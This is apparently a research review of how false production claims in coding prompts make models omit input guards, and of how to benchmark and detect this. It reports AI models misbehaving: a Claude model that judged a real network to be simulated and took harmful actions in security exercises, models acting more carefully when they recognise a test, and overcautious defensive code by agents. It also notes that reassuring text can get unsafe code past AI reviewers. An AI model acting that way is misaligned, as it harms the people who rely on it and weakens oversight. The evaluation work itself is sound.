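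The closest training experiment is in mathematics. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models on about 40,000 solvable competition problems. Each problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, while wrong answers and refusals both earned 0, so a guess could earn more than a refusal but never less.

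After this training, the models refused at most 16% of unanswerable questions, and in most tests they refused almost none. One question asked which number someone had erased from a set of consecutive numbers on a blackboard, but the researchers had deleted the information that the set started at 1. The trained model assumed there were 18 numbers and gave a confident answer.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded only refusals on those. On their own test of unanswerable problems, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate rose from zero to 75%, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rose from 2% to 90%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model hardly changed. Accuracy on solvable problems mostly fell by a few points, and by as much as ten on one small set.

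Later work on missing premises supports the view that the training mix matters. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) used 120,000 incomplete questions to teach models to ask for the missing fact, abstain, or give a conditional answer, which is much like a function with a written precondition. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found on 450 hard mathematics problems that training of this general kind needn't make a model worse at difficult ones.

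Like FPBench's deletions, however, these experiments removed information, so a model could learn to notice gaps and still believe everything it reads.

Some evidence also points away from contest training as the explanation. He and colleagues added limits that were meant to be false to the constraints of LiveCodeBench problems, where contest problems usually state their limits. Pass rates fell less than they did with claims about sorted lists in ordinary short functions. However, some of the added limits happened to be true, which makes the comparison less clear.

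Some training tests do include invalid inputs. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025), another system that generates tests for reinforcement learning, includes them among its corner cases. These tests may encourage guards less than they seem to, because the system accepts an input as a test if two reference solutions give the same output for it. If neither solution has a guard and both print 0 for an invalid input, a program that rejects the input fails the test.

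A proper test would be to train two copies of a model on the same contest problems and then give both false claims about production conditions. During training, some of the hidden tests for one copy would break the problems' stated limits. If both copies relied on the false claims equally often, contest training would be an unlikely cause.

### No view of production

The simplest explanation is that the model can't tell whether the claim is true. If the request reads the same either way and the model sees nothing else, it has to treat true and false claims alike, apart from random variation, no matter how capable it is.

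But this explains only why the model doesn't recognise the false claim. The model could add a guard to the code without recognising that the claim is false, so a missing guard must have some further cause, such as a tendency to write short code or to accept stated limits.

Lack of access doesn't fully explain the problem, because models can still fail when they have the relevant evidence. In a test by He and colleagues, a model miscounted even numbers despite an unsorted example in the prompt. The models that Li and colleagues tested often failed to mention comments that the adjacent code contradicted.

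Coding agents can check claims themselves, but they do so selectively. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) examined false statements that agents made while working on SWE-bench Pro, which consists of programming tasks in existing software. The agents rarely misunderstood the task and more often misunderstood the code, which they had read only in part. A third of the confirmed faulty claims misstated what the existing code did. Only about one in nine referred to something wrong or nonexistent, so most of the claims sounded plausible until someone traced the code.

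In one patch, a method never ran because the program that loaded the settings validated only the top-level sections, so the patch accepted invalid settings that the task required it to reject. The agent could have found this by following the calls. Although these claims came from the agents themselves rather than a developer, an agent that misreads files it has opened may well fail to check a developer's remark against files it never opened.

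A model can also keep believing a false statement about its surroundings despite evidence against it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in which prompts told Claude models that they had no internet access, although a configuration mistake had given them access. One model investigated at length whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. Another kept describing its surroundings as simulated. Separate copies of that model, shown the same outputs without the earlier history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic describes this as biased reasoning that favoured continuing the task, and found no single root cause. In a simulated replication, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for the earlier one, and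 Anthropic suspects that changes in training explain at least some of the improvement. The assessment concerns the models' actions during security exercises more than code they wrote for others, so its rates don't carry over to a request for a discount function.

### Would more capable models do better?

If models accept claims because they lack access to the evidence, better agents should make fewer mistakes about claims that can be checked in the project files. They will more often find the second caller of a function, or the import route that skips the cleaning step. Better searching doesn't help a model that sees only one message, and it can't confirm a claim about next year's traffic. When a claim can't be checked, a more capable model can improve only by judging better when to add a guard.

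The results give no reason to expect greater capability alone to reduce suppression. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each corrected more than 96% of false premises presented on their own, but their correction rates differed enormously when the premises were part of a task. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B showed suppression less often than GPT-5.1. Because models with similar factual ability differed so much, training probably matters more than factual knowledge.

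When stated and unstated goals conflict, a more capable model could do better or worse. It should be better at inferring what a developer would want, but also better at satisfying the requirements the developer wrote down. In *Usability as a Weapon*, GPT-5.2-chat's first solutions were secure more often than GPT-5.1-chat's, but almost the same share of those secure solutions became insecure when the researchers added features.

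If contest training is responsible, models made more capable by more of it could rely on stated limits even more. One result from He and colleagues is consistent with this. When three sizes of Qwen model read a false claim before writing tests, the share of tests that included a list violating the claim fell by 9.6 percentage points for the smallest model, 12.9 for the middle one and 18.9 for the largest. The trend could equally mean that larger models follow the prompt more closely, whatever problems they trained on.

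## How a benchmark can test misleading production context

To measure how often a false production claim leads a model to drop a guard, researchers have to change the claim and keep the rest of the request the same. They also have to know beforehand which guard the code needs and which inputs would show that it is missing. The discount function suits this test because its guard is a two-line range check, and a discount of 150% shows whether the model included it.

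### Choosing tasks with a known guard

A task can only show that a false claim makes a model omit a guard if the model normally writes that guard. *ContractEval* (Lim, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether code from five open models rejected inputs that broke a function's preconditions. With ordinary prompts, the models had first-attempt pass rates of 75 to 82% on the usual tests, but their code enforced the preconditions 0% of the time, so a false claim couldn't have lowered that rate. When the prompt stated the preconditions, the rate rose only to 23 to 41%. So the first step is to run each candidate task several times without a claim and keep the tasks where the guard usually appears.

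The researchers should then write three versions of the program themselves. A guarded version should pass every test. A version that trusts the claim should pass the ordinary tests and fail the ones outside the claimed range. If it passes every test, the claim makes no difference, as with the problem about 100 passengers. A version that rejects every input should fail the ordinary tests; otherwise, a useless program could score as safe. *A.S.E 2.0*, a benchmark of 145 security tasks, includes a check of this last kind, and its researchers had to strengthen the tests for six tasks before every task passed the check.

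### Four versions of each request

A sound benchmark should add a fourth version, with a true claim, to the three versions of each problem that He and colleagues used, because a good model should be able to benefit from correct information.

| Version | Added sentence | What the shop's server does |
|---|---|---|
| No claim | None | Passes on any percentage |
| Harmless sentence | "The shop opened in 2014 and sells mugs." | Passes on any percentage |
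| True claim | "The percentage is always 0 to 100." | Rejects other percentages before calling the function |
| False claim | "The percentage is always 0 to 100." | Passes on any percentage |

The true and false claims use the same words, and only the surrounding program differs. If the wording also differed, nobody could tell whether the model had reacted to the truth of the claim or to its phrasing.

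A model that sees only the user's message gets the same request whether the claim is true or false, so the researchers can generate its code once and judge it under both sets of conditions. An agent can read the server's code and find out whether the claim is true. If an agent keeps the guard in 80 of 100 tasks when the claim is false but in only 55 when it is true, the 25-point gap suggests that it often checks the claim.

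The harmless sentence should state a fact and have about the same length and position as the claim. The claim should not come with permission to rely on it. Researchers can test the effect of adding that permission in a fifth version.

### What to run and what to record

The ordinary tests for the discount function use percentages from 0 to 100. The tests outside the claimed range use values such as 150 and −10, and they should accept any safe response, whatever the wording of the error message. The researchers also have to decide beforehand whether silently lowering 150% to 100% counts as safe.

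If a function has several preconditions, each test should break one and satisfy the rest. *Do Large Language Models Respect Contracts?* (Lim, Hahn and colleagues, 2025), which presents an earlier version of their benchmark, describes how to produce such tests automatically. The method translates the preconditions into logic and gives them to a *solver*, a program that searches for values meeting a set of logical conditions. For a function that takes a positive radius and a positive height, the solver can return a radius of −2.5 and a height of 5. If both were negative, code that checked only the height would reject the input and appear to check the radius too. A function with n preconditions has 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of violations, or seven for three preconditions, and the solver discards any combination whose conditions contradict each other.

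To test a claim about security, researchers need an exploit, a working attack whose success or failure they can observe. For the invoice function, the exploit requests `../customers.csv` and checks whether the customer list comes back. For a claim about low traffic, the test has to force two orders to overlap.

The researchers should also check the model's comments and the text around the code for a warning that the function depends on the claim, a question about whether the user is sure, or a statement of the precondition. They should record these separately from whether the code includes the guard, since a model can keep the guard without mentioning it or drop it with a clear warning. Some models will respond with a question and write no code until they get a reply. A fixed reply, such as "I'm not sure, please use your judgment", lets the test continue without giving one model more help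 than another.

### Is it fair to fail code that believed the prompt?

Suppose a developer writes that a list is guaranteed to be sorted, the model uses binary search, and the hidden tests include an unsorted list. The code is correct under the conditions stated in the prompt, so failing it may penalize the model for relying on the developer's guarantee. The benchmark paper *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* supports this objection, calling inputs that violate preconditions "unreasonable to use for evaluating" code from language models.

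Lim and colleagues take the opposite view of the same kind of benchmark, arguing that filtering out invalid inputs inflates scores and rewards code that is "fundamentally fragile". The two sides disagree about whether a precondition is a promise the caller makes or a rule the function must enforce. Both are normal uses of the word, and it is often unclear from a request which one the developer means.

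The objection is right about blame. A wrong result on an unsorted list shows that the code is unsafe where it will run, but not that the model should have known the list would be unsorted. A benchmark that only estimates how much harm false claims cause can therefore use these tests fairly. The objection matters more when people use the score to rank or train models, because they are then rewarding models for distrusting the developer. Researchers can deal with this in three ways.

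Researchers can put evidence against the claim in the repository. For the discount function, this could be a second caller that adds coupons together and can pass in a discount of 110%. The code then contradicts the developer's claim, so an agent that relies on the claim has missed or ignored evidence it could have found. But such a test also measures how well the agent searches. Researchers need to log whether the agent opened the relevant file before it wrote the function, or they can't tell whether it ignored the evidence or never saw it.

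A benchmark can limit its tests to guards that need little code and computation. A model can do everything the developer asked and still include a two-line range check, so a test that expects the check doesn't reward disobedience. This limit excludes tests that expect a model to check a million-item list before every search, where the objection that they reward disobedience is strongest.

A benchmark can also score disclosure separately, as Li and colleagues did for faulty premises. If a model writes a function that relies on sorted input and says so, a developer who wrongly said the input was sorted has a chance to correct the mistake. A model could raise this score by attaching the same warning to every answer, so the benchmark should also count warnings in the versions of each task without a claim. Warnings also don't help if an agent's code is deployed before anyone reads them.

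Guards that take little effort to add are the best basis for a headline score, because they work for models with and without tools and don't require judging what the model should have looked up. Planted evidence is worth adding for agents.

### An example with 100 tasks

Suppose researchers run 100 tasks of this kind once per version, with invented results:

| Version | Tasks where the code kept the guard |
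|---|---|
| No claim | 90 |
| Harmless sentence | 89 |
| False claim | 60 |

Compared with the request containing the harmless sentence, the false claim has an effect of 89 − 60 = 29 percentage points. Comparing it with the original request would give 30 points, but one of those could come from adding any sentence. If the harmless sentence had reduced the count to 70, the false claim's effect would be only 10 points, and most of the 30-point drop would come from the model's sensitivity to extra text.

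The same 100 tasks appear in every version, so the researchers can also see which ones changed. Say that 31 tasks had the guard with the harmless sentence and lost it with the false claim, while two went the other way (89 − 31 + 2 = 60). The standard error of the difference is then

√(31 + 2 − 29²/100) / 100 ≈ 0.050

or about 5 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19 to 39 points. The claim clearly has an effect, but 100 tasks don't determine its size very precisely.

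### Why true claims need their own score

A model that ignores every claim would keep 90 guards in all versions. The claims would have zero effect on its code, so it would get a perfect score on the comparison above. The benchmark would therefore reward the model for ignoring what developers say, even when it is true and using it would help them.

The remedy is to measure how much faster or simpler a model's code becomes when it relies on true claims. The discount function can't show a gain in speed, because its guard takes almost no time to run. Measuring speed requires other tasks, such as searching a long list, where code can use binary search if the claim that the list is sorted is true. But these are also the tasks where it is least fair to fail a model for believing a false claim. It therefore makes sense to use two sets of tasks. One would have quick guards and measure the harm from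 false claims. The other would have slow checks and only true claims, and would measure the benefit of relying on them.

*Can Large Language Models Recover Semantic Optimization Opportunities That Compilers Miss?* (2026) offers a way to score speed. A model receives a program and must find a property of it that allows a faster version, give evidence for it, and either supply the new code, report that it has none, or abstain. The baseline is the original program's shortest running time after heavy compiler optimisation, so a model gets no credit for improvements the compiler would have made anyway.

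Simplicity is harder to score, but *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a benchmark of unnecessary defensive work by coding agents, contains rules for labelling guards, backups, confirmation steps and other precautions that the known facts don't require. A reviewer imagines the task without the fact that makes the precaution unnecessary. If the precaution would then be reasonable, the agent has overreacted to a real concern. If not, the precaution is generic hedging. An overreaction of one or two lines counts as minor, while a new file, a fallback or a backup procedure counts as clear. A benchmark of production claims could ignore minor overreactions, so that when the claim is true, a model would be penalised for building a configurable validation system but not for keeping the range check.

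### A.S.E 2.0: context as the variable

*A.S.E 2.0* (November 2026) is the closest precedent for such a benchmark, because it varies the code that a model is given around a task. Its 145 tasks come from 144 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in 51 open-source projects and cover 28 types of weakness and seven programming languages. For each task, the researchers took the last vulnerable version of the project, removed the code that the fix had changed, and described what the missing code should do. The description names no attack or defence, and the model is not told that the task concerns security.

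Each program then gets one of four results:

- *Unbuildable*: the project doesn't build or start with the new code.
- *Incorrect*: the code fails a functional test.
- *Correct but exploitable*: it passes every functional test, but the exploit works.
- *Secure*: it passes every functional test and the exploit has no effect.

Because the functional tests come before the exploit, code that turns everyone away counts as incorrect and can't pass for secure.

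The effect of a context s on a task t is

Δ(s, t) = SecRate(s, t) − SecRate(Local-only, t)

where SecRate is the share of runs that produce secure code, and "Local-only" means that the model sees just the file it has to complete. If the code is secure in two of three runs with the added context and in none without it, the effect is two thirds. For production claims, s would be the false claim, the harmless sentence would replace Local-only, and the share of runs with a guard would replace SecRate. The average effect in the invented example would be −29 points.

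The researchers compared 13 methods of choosing context and six control conditions on six models, including GPT-5.4, with three runs per task. This produced 49,590 programs.

| What the model saw besides the target file | Correct | Secure | Correct but exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.9% | 12.6% | 44.3% |
| Security code from another project (placebo) | 56.2% | 12.9% | 43.3% |
| A general reminder about security | 55.1% | 13.9% | 41.2% |
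| Code that Claude Code selected | 63.8% | 16.3% | 47.5% |
| The path of untrusted input, with its checks | 61.2% | 18.1% | 43.1% |
| The relevant safeguards, chosen by experts | 62.3% | 24.8% | 37.5% |

Eleven of the methods select code that should help the program work. They changed the share of correct programs by −4.8 to +8.2 points, but the share of secure ones by only −1.1 to +3.7, with Claude Code's selection doing best on security. A twelfth method, which adds outside knowledge about security, raised the share of secure programs by 4.2 points. The thirteenth traces untrusted input to the sensitive operation it reaches and includes the checks along the way. It raised the share by 5.5 points, the only statistically significant gain among the 13.

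The researchers also edited single pieces of context, which is closer to adding one sentence to a request. Removing one kind of safeguard from the experts' selection lowered the secure share by 3.9 to 8.1 points. Replacing it with irrelevant code of the same length produced almost the same drops, so they came from the missing safeguard rather than the shorter prompt. Inserting one insecure example raised the share of correct but exploitable programs by 6.3 points, compared with 0.6 for irrelevant code of equal length. These length-matched edits serve as controls, like the harmless sentence in the four-version design.

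One task shows why the exploit and the functional tests have to be specific. OpenEMR, a medical records system, once let any logged-in user amend a patient's record. With general security advice in the prompt, models tended to write code that checked only that the user was logged in, which doesn't stop the attacker, or that required administrator rights, which locks out the clinician who should be able to make the change. Only one of 18 programs was secure. With the experts' selection, 12 of 18 were secure, and four of the other six checked the permission only after processing the request. A scorer who just searched the code for the text of a permission check would have accepted many of the failures.

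If a benchmark plants evidence in a repository that contradicts the user's claim, such as a second caller, many agents will probably miss it. The agents tested saw the relevant safeguard in only 27 to 36% of their attempts. When they saw and used it, 34.5% of the programs were secure, compared with 12.7% when they never saw it. In 41% of the attempts where they saw it, they didn't use it, and only 15.8% of those programs were secure. Agents that saw a safeguard may have been working on easier tasks, so these differences don't measure how much seeing it helped.

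Adding false production claims to the prompts in *A.S.E 2.0* would not alone make it a good test of those claims, because models already produce so little secure code on it. With only the target file, they complete 12.6% of the tasks securely, or about 18 of 145. For the 25 access control tasks, the rate is 2.0%, or half a task, so a false claim such as "only our staff can open this page" could hardly lower it. Even with the experts' selection, the access control rate is 17.6%, or between four and five tasks. The injection tasks are more promising, with 28.0% of 42 secure under that selection, but a direct test would still need many more tasks where models normally write the guard.

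### Running the code or scanning it

Exploits take a lot of work to write, so many studies judge security by *static analysis*, which searches code for risky patterns without running it. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues found in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (January 2026) that this can greatly overstate security. They tested three methods meant to make models write safer code. SVEN steers a model with a learned prefix, SafeCoder trains it on secure examples, and PromSec rewrites the prompt until a scanner finds no more weaknesses. They checked the results with two scanners (CodeQL and Bandit), GPT-4o as a judge, and unit tests that cover both function and security.

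| Method | Secure by CodeQL | Secure by Bandit | Secure by GPT-4o | Secure and working by unit tests | Doesn't run correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 61.2% | 7.0% | 5.8% | 46.0% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 54.6% | 10.1% | 3.0% | 37.0% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 80.7% | 20.6% | 13.3% | 60.0% |

CodeQL's figures are 7.4 to 21.6 times as high as those from the unit tests. In one case, both scanners and GPT-4o rated a function produced by PromSec as secure, even though it treated a web request as the wrong type of object and crashed as soon as it ran.

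These multiples don't mean that CodeQL missed nearly every security hole. They combine holes it missed with programs that don't work at all, and a broken program contains few patterns for a scanner to find. *A.S.E 2.0* separates the two, because it compared scanners with exploits only on the 28,984 programs that passed their functional tests. The scanners rated 48% of those secure, while 24% withstood the exploit, so the overstatement was about twofold. They missed 40% of the exploitable programs and raised an alarm on 27% of the ones that withstood the attack. (Some of those alarms may be right, since a program can resist one exploit and fall to another.)

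Tessa and colleagues also report a combined score that counts a program only if every scanner, GPT-4o and the unit tests all approve it: 7.0% for SVEN, 10.2% for SafeCoder and 15.5% for PromSec. These scores can't be correct as described, because each is higher than the share of programs that passed the unit tests alone. If the combined scores are correct, CodeQL still overstated security by a factor of about 6 to 9. All three methods use models that are old by late 2026, such as CodeLlama and GPT-3.5, so the low rates of secure code are weak evidence about current systems.

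When researchers reversed the security advice in prompts, for example from "validate inputs" to "disable input validation", the share of secure and working programs with PromSec fell from 13.3% to 3.1%. The CodeQL scanner's rating rose from 98.5% to 99.4%, so a benchmark of misleading context that relied on it would have reported that the reversed advice made the code slightly safer.

### Selection, judges, leaks and chance

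Testing only tasks where the model first wrote safe code can produce an apparent regression that the false claim didn't cause. Suppose a model writes the guard half the time on every task, whatever the prompt. Researchers run 100 tasks, keep the 50 where the guard appeared, and run those again with a false claim. About 25 will lose the guard, an apparent regression of 50%, even though the claim had no effect. The rates in *Usability as a Weapon* may include some of this error. Researchers can correct for it by also running the same 50 tasks with the harmless sentence. About 25 would lose the guard there too, so the difference between the two conditions would be about zero. Researchers can also select tasks with one set of runs and measure the baseline with a new set.

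Task selection also complicates comparisons between models. If each model is tested only on the tasks it first solved safely, a stronger model gets more tasks, and probably harder ones. Researchers should therefore also report results on the tasks that every model first solved safely.

A second model can help with judging, but it makes its own mistakes. GPT-4o's verdicts were much closer to the unit test results than the scanners' were, yet it rated more than three times as many of SafeCoder's programs secure as the tests did. Running the code is enough to check for guards. Deciding whether a model warned the developer requires reading its answer, which a judge model can reasonably do if people label a sample for comparison. In *A.S.E 2.0*, two researchers labelled 200 exploitable programs by hand to check automatic labels for why the code had failed. The agreement was 0.81, where 0 is chance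 and 1 is perfect. The judge also shouldn't be told which version of the request an answer belongs to, since it may be more likely to find a warning if it is told that the claim was false.

Leaked tasks could hide the effect of a false claim. If a model has memorised the standard solution to a problem, it may reproduce the guard largely regardless of the claim. *A.S.E 2.0* flagged programs that nearly copied the original or the fixed code, and rewrote 40 tasks without changing what the code does. The secure share differed by at most 1.6 points on the rewritten tasks, but only 19 of the 145 tasks date from 2024 or later, and the paper does not rule out leakage. Once a benchmark of production claims makes its prompts public, models may also learn that a sentence such as "the input is always sorted" signals a trap, and behave more carefully in the test than they would with a real developer.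 The tasks with true claims offer some protection, because a model that treats every such sentence as a trap will write slow code for them.

Models also give different answers to the same request. *A.S.E 2.0* ran each task three times to reduce this noise. Even with 145 tasks and six models, by its own calculation it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5.6 points, and most of the differences between its methods and the target file alone were smaller. More runs don't make up for having too few kinds of task. Six projects supplied 67 of the 145 tasks, and tasks from one project tend to resemble each other, so *A.S.E 2.0* treated the project as the unit when calculating uncertainty. Similarly, 100 range checks from one web shop would provide much less evidence than 100 guards from 100 different programs.

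## Why tests and reviews can miss the failure

Researchers who build a benchmark know which claim is false, so they can test the code with inputs that violate it, but a developer who believes the claim doesn't know to try those inputs. Suppose the web shop's developer asks a model to test the discount function and pastes in the original request, including the remark that the percentage is always 0 to 100. The model might reasonably test only discounts of 0, 25 and 100%, and the function would pass those tests with or without the range check.

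More tests of the same kind don't help. If each test independently had a 5% chance of exposing the missing check, five tests would all miss it 77% of the time, and 30 tests would all miss it 21% of the time. But if the test writer only tries values from 0 to 100, no test can expose it.

A test writer is one kind of *verifier*, a model or program that scores candidate code, selects it or writes tests for it. The developer in this example needs *independent evidence* about the code, meaning evidence that doesn't rely on the claim being tested.

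### Choosing among 64 programs

Some coding systems write several programs for one request and use tests to choose between them. He and colleagues studied this in the second half of their experiment by having each model write 64 programs per task. A verifier received the same version of the request, with or without the false claim, and wrote extra tests. The system then chose the program that passed the largest share of those tests, or the earliest one if several tied. If 16 of 64 discount functions had a range check and all 64 passed the verifier's tests, the system would choose a function with the check only one time in four.

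The hidden tests then showed whether the chosen program was correct. A task counts as a trap if at least one of the 64 programs passes the hidden tests but the chosen one fails. He and colleagues call the share of such tasks Trap@64. Some traps occur with the original request too, because the verifier's tests are imperfect, so the effect of the false claim is the increase. These are the results on HumanEval+:

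| Model | Choice correct, original request | Choice correct, false claim | Traps, original request | Traps, false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 82.07% | 77.03% | 12.41% | 12.84% |
| Qwen-14B | 85.23% | 75.17% | 8.05% | 9.40% |
| Qwen-32B | 85.81% | 72.00% | 4.73% | 12.00% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 72.86% | 63.89% | 21.43% | 25.69% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.67% | 73.33% | 8.67% | 13.33% |

The false claim lowered the share of correct choices in all eleven model-benchmark pairs, by 4.35 to 13.81 percentage points. Traps also became more common in every pair, although the increase was statistically significant in only four pairs when each was considered separately.

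Of the 13.81-point drop in correct choices for Qwen-32B on HumanEval+, 6.54 points come from tasks where none of the 64 programs was correct any more, and 7.27 come from additional traps. The two parts are about equal over all eleven pairs, so no method of choosing among the programs could undo roughly half of the drop.

Selection was still better than taking the first program. With the false claim, Qwen-32B's first attempts on HumanEval+ were correct 69.44% of the time, and the chosen programs were correct 72.00% of the time. But in all eight pairs that used the claim about sorted input, choosing from 64 programs with the claim gave worse results than a single attempt without it. On LiveCodeBench, where the false claim was about input size, selection with the claim gave better results than a single attempt without it.

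### What the tests left out

He and colleagues counted how many of the lists that the verifier's tests pass to the function were unsorted. On HumanEval+, between 41% and 44% were unsorted without the false claim. The claim lowered this share by 9.6, 12.9 and 18.9 points for the three Qwen models, from smallest to largest. On MBPP, the drops were 15.4, 11.8 and 18.7 points, so the effect may not generally grow with model size. The harmless sentence changed the share by about three points at most.

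The verifiers were told to cover diverse inputs but to "stay within the input constraints stated in the prompt", so a verifier that treated the claim as a constraint was right to leave out unsorted lists. The drop might be smaller if the instructions didn't mention constraints, though a developer who asks for tests of a specification usually wants them to stay within its constraints.

Another experiment gives stronger evidence that including the false claim in the verifier's prompt made its tests worse. The researchers kept the programs Qwen-7B had written with the claim in its prompt, and removed the claim only from the verifier's prompt. The share of traps fell by 2.86 points with Qwen-7B as the verifier, 4.29 with GPT-4o-mini and 7.86 with Qwen-32B. When they left the claim in the verifier's prompt and used 30 of its tests instead of five, the share didn't change on HumanEval+ and fell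 by 2.59 points on MBPP.

However, counting unsorted lists is a crude way to judge the tests. The faulty program for exchanging even numbers assumes that everything after the first even number is also even. It handles the unsorted list 3, 1, 2 correctly but can fail on the sorted list 2, 5. A test input has to violate the assumption the program relies on, which may differ slightly from what the developer claimed.

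### Predicting and repairing bad choices

This may be why the content of the tests barely helped predict traps. He and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to estimate, before anyone ran the hidden tests, which tasks were traps. Its score was how often it rated a randomly chosen trap as riskier than a randomly chosen other task, so guessing would score 0.5. With features of the tests' content, such as the number of tests and the share with unsorted lists, the model scored 0.539. Adding features that describe how the 64 programs scored and which tests each one passed raised this to 0.846.

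A predictor trained on Qwen-7B's results also worked on Qwen-32B's. Among the fifth of tasks it rated riskiest, 36.8% were traps, compared with 10.1% of all tasks, and that fifth contained about three quarters of all traps. When a predictor trained on HumanEval+ was applied to MBPP, the riskiest fifth contained at most 43% of the traps. Developers could use such a predictor to decide which tasks to check first, but most of the tasks it flags are not traps.

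The researchers then tried several repairs, mainly with Qwen-7B on HumanEval+:

| Repair | Correct choices | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.03% | – |
| More tests from the same verifier | 78.00% | +0.97 |
| More candidate programs | 76.67% | −0.36 |
| New programs written without the claim, same verifier | 77.70% | +0.67 |
| The same new programs, preferred in near ties | 81.08% | +4.05 |
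| An auditor that looks for unjustified assumptions | 81.76% | +4.73 |
| The auditor, asked from several perspectives | 82.43% | +5.40 |

The auditor, GPT-4o-mini, read one candidate program and the task without the false claim, then rated how far the program relied on properties the task didn't guarantee, such as order or uniqueness. The system combined this rating with the verifier's score to make the final choice. It used the auditor and added the new programs to the candidates only on tasks that the predictor had flagged.

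These gains rest on few tasks. The percentages are consistent with a set of 148 tasks, in which the verifier chose a correct program for 114 and a correct program was available for 133. The best repair therefore gained eight of a possible 19 tasks, or 42%. This brought the result close to the 82.07% that the same model reached without any false claim, but the repairs might have raised that figure too.

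Much of the gain seems to come from the new programs, which were written without the false claim. Without any auditor, the system got six more tasks right just by preferring these programs when their scores were close to the best. In a separate comparison, an auditor that had seen the claim got only one fewer task right than one that hadn't. So having these programs and a reason to prefer them mattered more than hiding the claim from the auditor.

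Researchers could remove the false sentence because they had put it there. A developer whose request contains five production claims doesn't know which one to delete, and deleting all of them would remove true and useful information. The repairs were also weaker on other benchmarks. The best version gained 2.66 and 3.33 points with two models on MBPP, and between zero and 1.36 points on LiveCodeBench.

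### How well models review code

A reviewer can see in the code that the range check is missing, which is an advantage over a test writer who keeps to the claimed range. But models are often poor reviewers even without a misleading claim. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) collected 1,090 faulty pieces of work that ten coding agents had submitted as finished. They paired each with a correct version by the same agent and asked the ten models behind the agents to accept or reject every item.

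The reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven accepted 77 to 95% of the faulty versions. The other three, all OpenAI models, rejected 41 to 58% of the correct ones, though they were much less strict with their own work. In nearly all reviews, the reviewer wrote and ran tests, but the faulty version failed those tests and the correct one passed them in only 2 to 13% of pairs, depending on the reviewer.

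The faulty versions contained mistakes that an agent had already missed, so they were probably harder to spot than an average bug. The faulty versions are therefore a fair comparison for code that relies on a false claim, because that code has also passed its author's tests.

### Statements that change a reviewer's verdict

A review tool often receives information besides the code, such as the author's name, a description of the change and the results of earlier checks. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) changed one such detail at a time and kept the code fixed. The study tested eight models on 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions, each with a repaired version, and on about 2,200 vulnerable Java and Python code samples.

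Each statement had a reassuring and an alarming version. The researchers compared the share of vulnerable functions that a model flagged under each version, and expressed the difference as a percentage of the share it flagged with a neutral request. The average difference was 33.2% for statements describing the task or its consequences, 23.5% for statements about the result of an earlier analysis, and 18.4% for statements about the author's reputation.

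Statements about earlier analysis results are the closest to a production claim. Telling the models that an automated analysis had marked the C or C++ code as safe, instead of vulnerable, lowered the share of vulnerable functions they flagged by 41 percentage points for Llama 3.3 and 28 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but raised it by nine for GPT-5.2. With the milder statement that the code had or hadn't passed its checks before merging, the difference shrank to ten points for Claude and was no longer significant for GPT-5.2.

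Those gaps combine the effects of false comfort and false alarm. Compared with the neutral request, the word "safe" alone lowered Claude's score by about 12 points and Qwen3 Coder's by about 18. The statement that the code had passed its checks lowered their scores by 2.3 and 4.6 points, respectively.

The code author's stated reputation had no significant effect on Claude's overall detection rate in C and C++. When told that a senior security engineer wrote the code, Claude missed 12 vulnerabilities that it caught when told that a junior developer wrote it, but caught 15 that it missed in the junior developer case.

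Reassurance also reduced false alarms. Across all the C and C++ tests, the share of repaired functions that the models wrongly flagged rose and fell almost exactly with the share of vulnerable functions they flagged. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that the statements changed how willing the models were to flag code but didn't make them better at judging it. The effects may be larger than in ordinary use, because the models had to answer at once and explain themselves in at most ten words.

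Anyone who wants to get unsafe code past an automated reviewer can exploit this tendency too.

### False assurances and false alarms

A general label such as "safe" gives a reviewer nothing to check. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) used specific statements that the reviewer could compare with the code. They attached notes that appeared to come from an analysis tool to pairs of vulnerable and repaired C or C++ functions. Some notes were false assurances that a missing check existed. For example, one note reported that line 12 tested whether a number was at least zero, when line 12 was only a return statement. Other notes were false alarms that a check present in the repaired function was missing.

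The model deepseek-chat identified 64% of 83 vulnerable functions when given false assurances, compared with 75% when given true notes about the same operations. False assurances significantly lowered detection in four of seven other models from four companies, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms didn't significantly lower accuracy on repaired functions for any of the eleven model configurations in the study. They raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on these functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because they led the model to search for the check, which it found.

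The difference may arise because the models often don't check false assurances while reviewing. Deepseek-chat disputed the false alarms in 80% of its answers but the false assurances in only 28%. When Liu and Gao asked it in a separate request to check each note against the code, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it could recognise most of the false assurances. Proving that a check is absent is still somewhat harder than finding one that exists. The model refuted every false alarm in 48 of 57 repaired functions, but every false assurance in only 36 of the 57 vulnerable ones.

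Not every experiment finds that reassuring text misleads reviewers. Liu and Gao cite a study by Thornton in which misleading code comments had no significant effect on frontier models in a benchmark of 100 samples. In Liu and Gao's own tests, false assurances didn't affect qwen-plus on the main set of functions but lowered its score by 11 points on a later set.

The most promising wording for the notes presented each assurance as something to verify. It raised deepseek-chat's detection from 64% to 82% on the functions the researchers had used to compare several wordings, but only from 38% to 45% on new functions, an increase that wasn't significant. He et al. also report favourable settings that they picked after trying several, so their gains could shrink in the same way.

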